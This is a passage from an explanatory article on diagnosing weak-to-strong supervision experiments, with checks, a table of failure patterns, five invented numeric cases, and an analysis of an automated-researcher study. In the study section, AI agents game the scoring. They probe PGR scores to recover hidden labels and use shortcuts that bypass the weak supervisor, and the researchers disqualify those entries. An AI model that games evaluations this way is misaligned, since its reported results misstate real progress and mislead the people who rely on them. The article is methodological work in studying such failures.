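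1. Test the labels and the scoring code. The correct labels should score 100% when the researcher submits them as predictions, and a constant answer should score at chance. The supervisor should be about as accurate on the student's training items as on the test.
2. Compare the supervisor with chance, using balanced accuracy and enough items to detect a small signal.
3. Compare the ceiling with the attainable maximum, allowing for wrong reference labels. Compare it with the zero-shot baseline too, since a ceiling below that baseline is too low.
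4. Compare the gap with its standard error.
5. Train the student and run the controls.
6. Measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor, separately for the supervisor's right and wrong answers.

Scoring code needs extra care when models write free-form answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. If training changes how a student writes its answers, its score under such a checker could rise or fall sharply with no change in ability.

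Agreement comes last because it means little until the other checks have passed. Two saturated models agree on almost everything even if neither has copied the other.

The table shows the pattern that each condition usually leaves on a two-way task.

| Condition | Supervisor and ceiling | Controls | Agreement with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels or scoring code | Implausible, such as far below chance | Correct labels don't score 100% | Meaningless |
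| Supervisor guessing | Supervisor at chance, ceiling well above | Ordinary, shuffled and flipped labels give similar students | Not evidence about weak supervision |
| Saturation | Both near the attainable maximum | Zero-shot baseline is often high too | High without copying |
| No capability gap | Equal, at any level | Even flipped labels bring little gain over the supervisor | Depends on how far their errors overlap |
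| Ceiling too low | Ceiling close to the supervisor or below it | Zero-shot baseline or flipped-label student beats the ceiling | Can't explain the missing gap |
| Student copies | Supervisor above chance, clear gap | Flipped labels work much better; a printed verdict changes little | High on right and wrong answers |
| New errors cancel corrections | Supervisor above chance, clear gap | A printed verdict raises agreement sharply | Lower on right and wrong answers |
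| Training helps without the supervisor | Clear gap | Shuffled labels work as well as the supervisor's | Not evidence that the supervisor helped |

### Five invented cases

Each case below is a balanced two-way task with 2,000 test items, 10,000 weak labels and a maximum attainable score of 97%. All scores are percentages. A dash marks a run the researcher didn't need because an earlier check had already settled the matter.

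| Case | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Zero-shot | Shuffled labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 | 54.0 | – | – |
| B | 95.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 94.0 | – | – |
| C | 74.0 | 73.6 | 74.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
| D | 70.0 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| E | 58.0 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |

In case A, the supervisor fails the second check. The 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 49% to 53%, so it may be no better than chance, and the 37-point gap does not make up for that. If the 10,000 weak labels are also right about half the time, the researcher needs a better supervisor or easier items.

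Case B is saturated. The ceiling is within a point of the attainable maximum. The gap of 0.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6, so the PGR of 0.4 is uninformative.

In Case C, where the pair appears to have no capability gap, the strong model scores 6.5 points higher zero-shot than after training on correct labels. That difference is about five standard errors, so the ceiling is too low. The researcher should fix the training before looking for another pair of models, and should also suspect the student's training.

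Case D passes the first four checks, and its null result is a real failure. The student scores 5.4 points below its zero-shot baseline, but scores 85% when trained on equally accurate labels with random errors. If it repeats 97% of the supervisor's right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, it is copying the supervisor, and the researcher should try a training method that discourages this.

Case E is ambiguous. The supervisor is clearly above chance, and the gap of 13 points is more than eight standard errors. However, its labels are only 58% accurate, so 10,000 of them carry about as much information as 256 correct ones. The flipped-label student also stays near the supervisor's score, which suggests that there were too few labels. But the ordinary student scores 3 points below its zero-shot baseline, which suggests that training hurt it. If the errors are independent, that difference is just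 under two standard errors, so it could be chance.

Retraining both students on a larger set of 40,000 labels would help to separate these possibilities. If only the flipped-label student improves, the problem is the pattern of the supervisor's errors. If both improve, the first experiment had too few labels. If neither does, the researcher should look for a fault in the student's training.

### Diagnosing the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

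Wen and colleagues report both a success and a null result. They had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from a half-billion-parameter one. The trained model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

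The researchers' choice of models covered two of the checks, whether the supervisor beat chance and how large the gap was. They also ran a zero-shot baseline with a highly optimised prompt. The main weakness was the scoring. The agents had unlimited access to PGR scores, so they could change the prediction for one item and work out the correct label from whether the PGR rose. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about.

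The maths and coding tasks had shortcuts that needed no weak supervision. In maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked. One agent also grouped the programs by which model had written them and used the groups to predict which were correct. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such shortcuts.

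Shuffling the supervisor's labels would reveal these shortcuts without anyone reading the agents' code, because a method that ignores the supervisor scores the same whatever the labels are. The same control would show how much of the 0.97 came from the supervisor. Several of the agents' best methods rely heavily on knowledge already in the strong model, like the method that looks for a direction in that model's activations.

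Results on other tasks suggest that the gain wasn't just luck on one test set. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods for chat to the maths and coding tasks, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much poorer for code.

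The null result came from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using data about which chat replies were more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78.

This method corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. It asks the strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies, and measures the probability the model gives each one. It also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of item, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the strong model's probabilities. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a probability of 90%, the combined probability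 of A falls to 21%, and the label changes to favor B. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the probability of A is 68%, so the label barely changes.

Wen and colleagues think the second situation explains their null result. They found that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they had it choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. This is plausible, since they observed the weak preferences directly and the failure on code had a similar cause.

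But weak preferences only explain why the labels hardly changed, and don't show that better labels would have helped. If Sonnet 4 scored just one point higher when trained on correct labels, a gain of 0.5 points would be half of the possible improvement. The gap could be small because the supervisor was already good, or because people disagree so often about helpfulness that no model can score much higher. Alternatively, the supervisor may have been close to guessing. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may be suited to the small models and the dataset on which the agents developed it.

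An effect "within the noise" may not be near zero. With a standard error of one point, for example, the 95% interval around the 0.5-point estimate would run from about −1.5 to 2.5 points. And since 0.5 was the best result among the configurations tried, it probably overstates the method's true effect.

Wen and colleagues give no supervisor, ceiling or zero-shot score for this trial. The table shows how these scores and two other measurements would help decide between the explanations.

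| Measurement | Would support their explanation | Would support an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 trained on correct labels | Scores well above the student | Scores about the same, so there was nothing to gain |
| Supervisor's accuracy | Clearly above chance and below the ceiling | Near chance or near the ceiling |
| Zero-shot accuracy, with and without reasoning first | Poor for a one-token choice, much better with reasoning | Poor both ways, so the model may lack the ability |
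| Accuracy of the labels before and after correction | Hardly changes | Improves clearly, but the student doesn't |
| Standard error of the 0.5-point gain | Small enough to rule out a useful effect | Large enough to allow one |

The ceiling is the most important check, because without a gap none of the other explanations would be needed. If there was a gap, the next check is the accuracy of the labels before and after correction, which requires some correct labels but no further training. If the method hardly improved the labels, repeating the trial with Sonnet 4 reasoning before it chooses would directly test the researchers' explanation.
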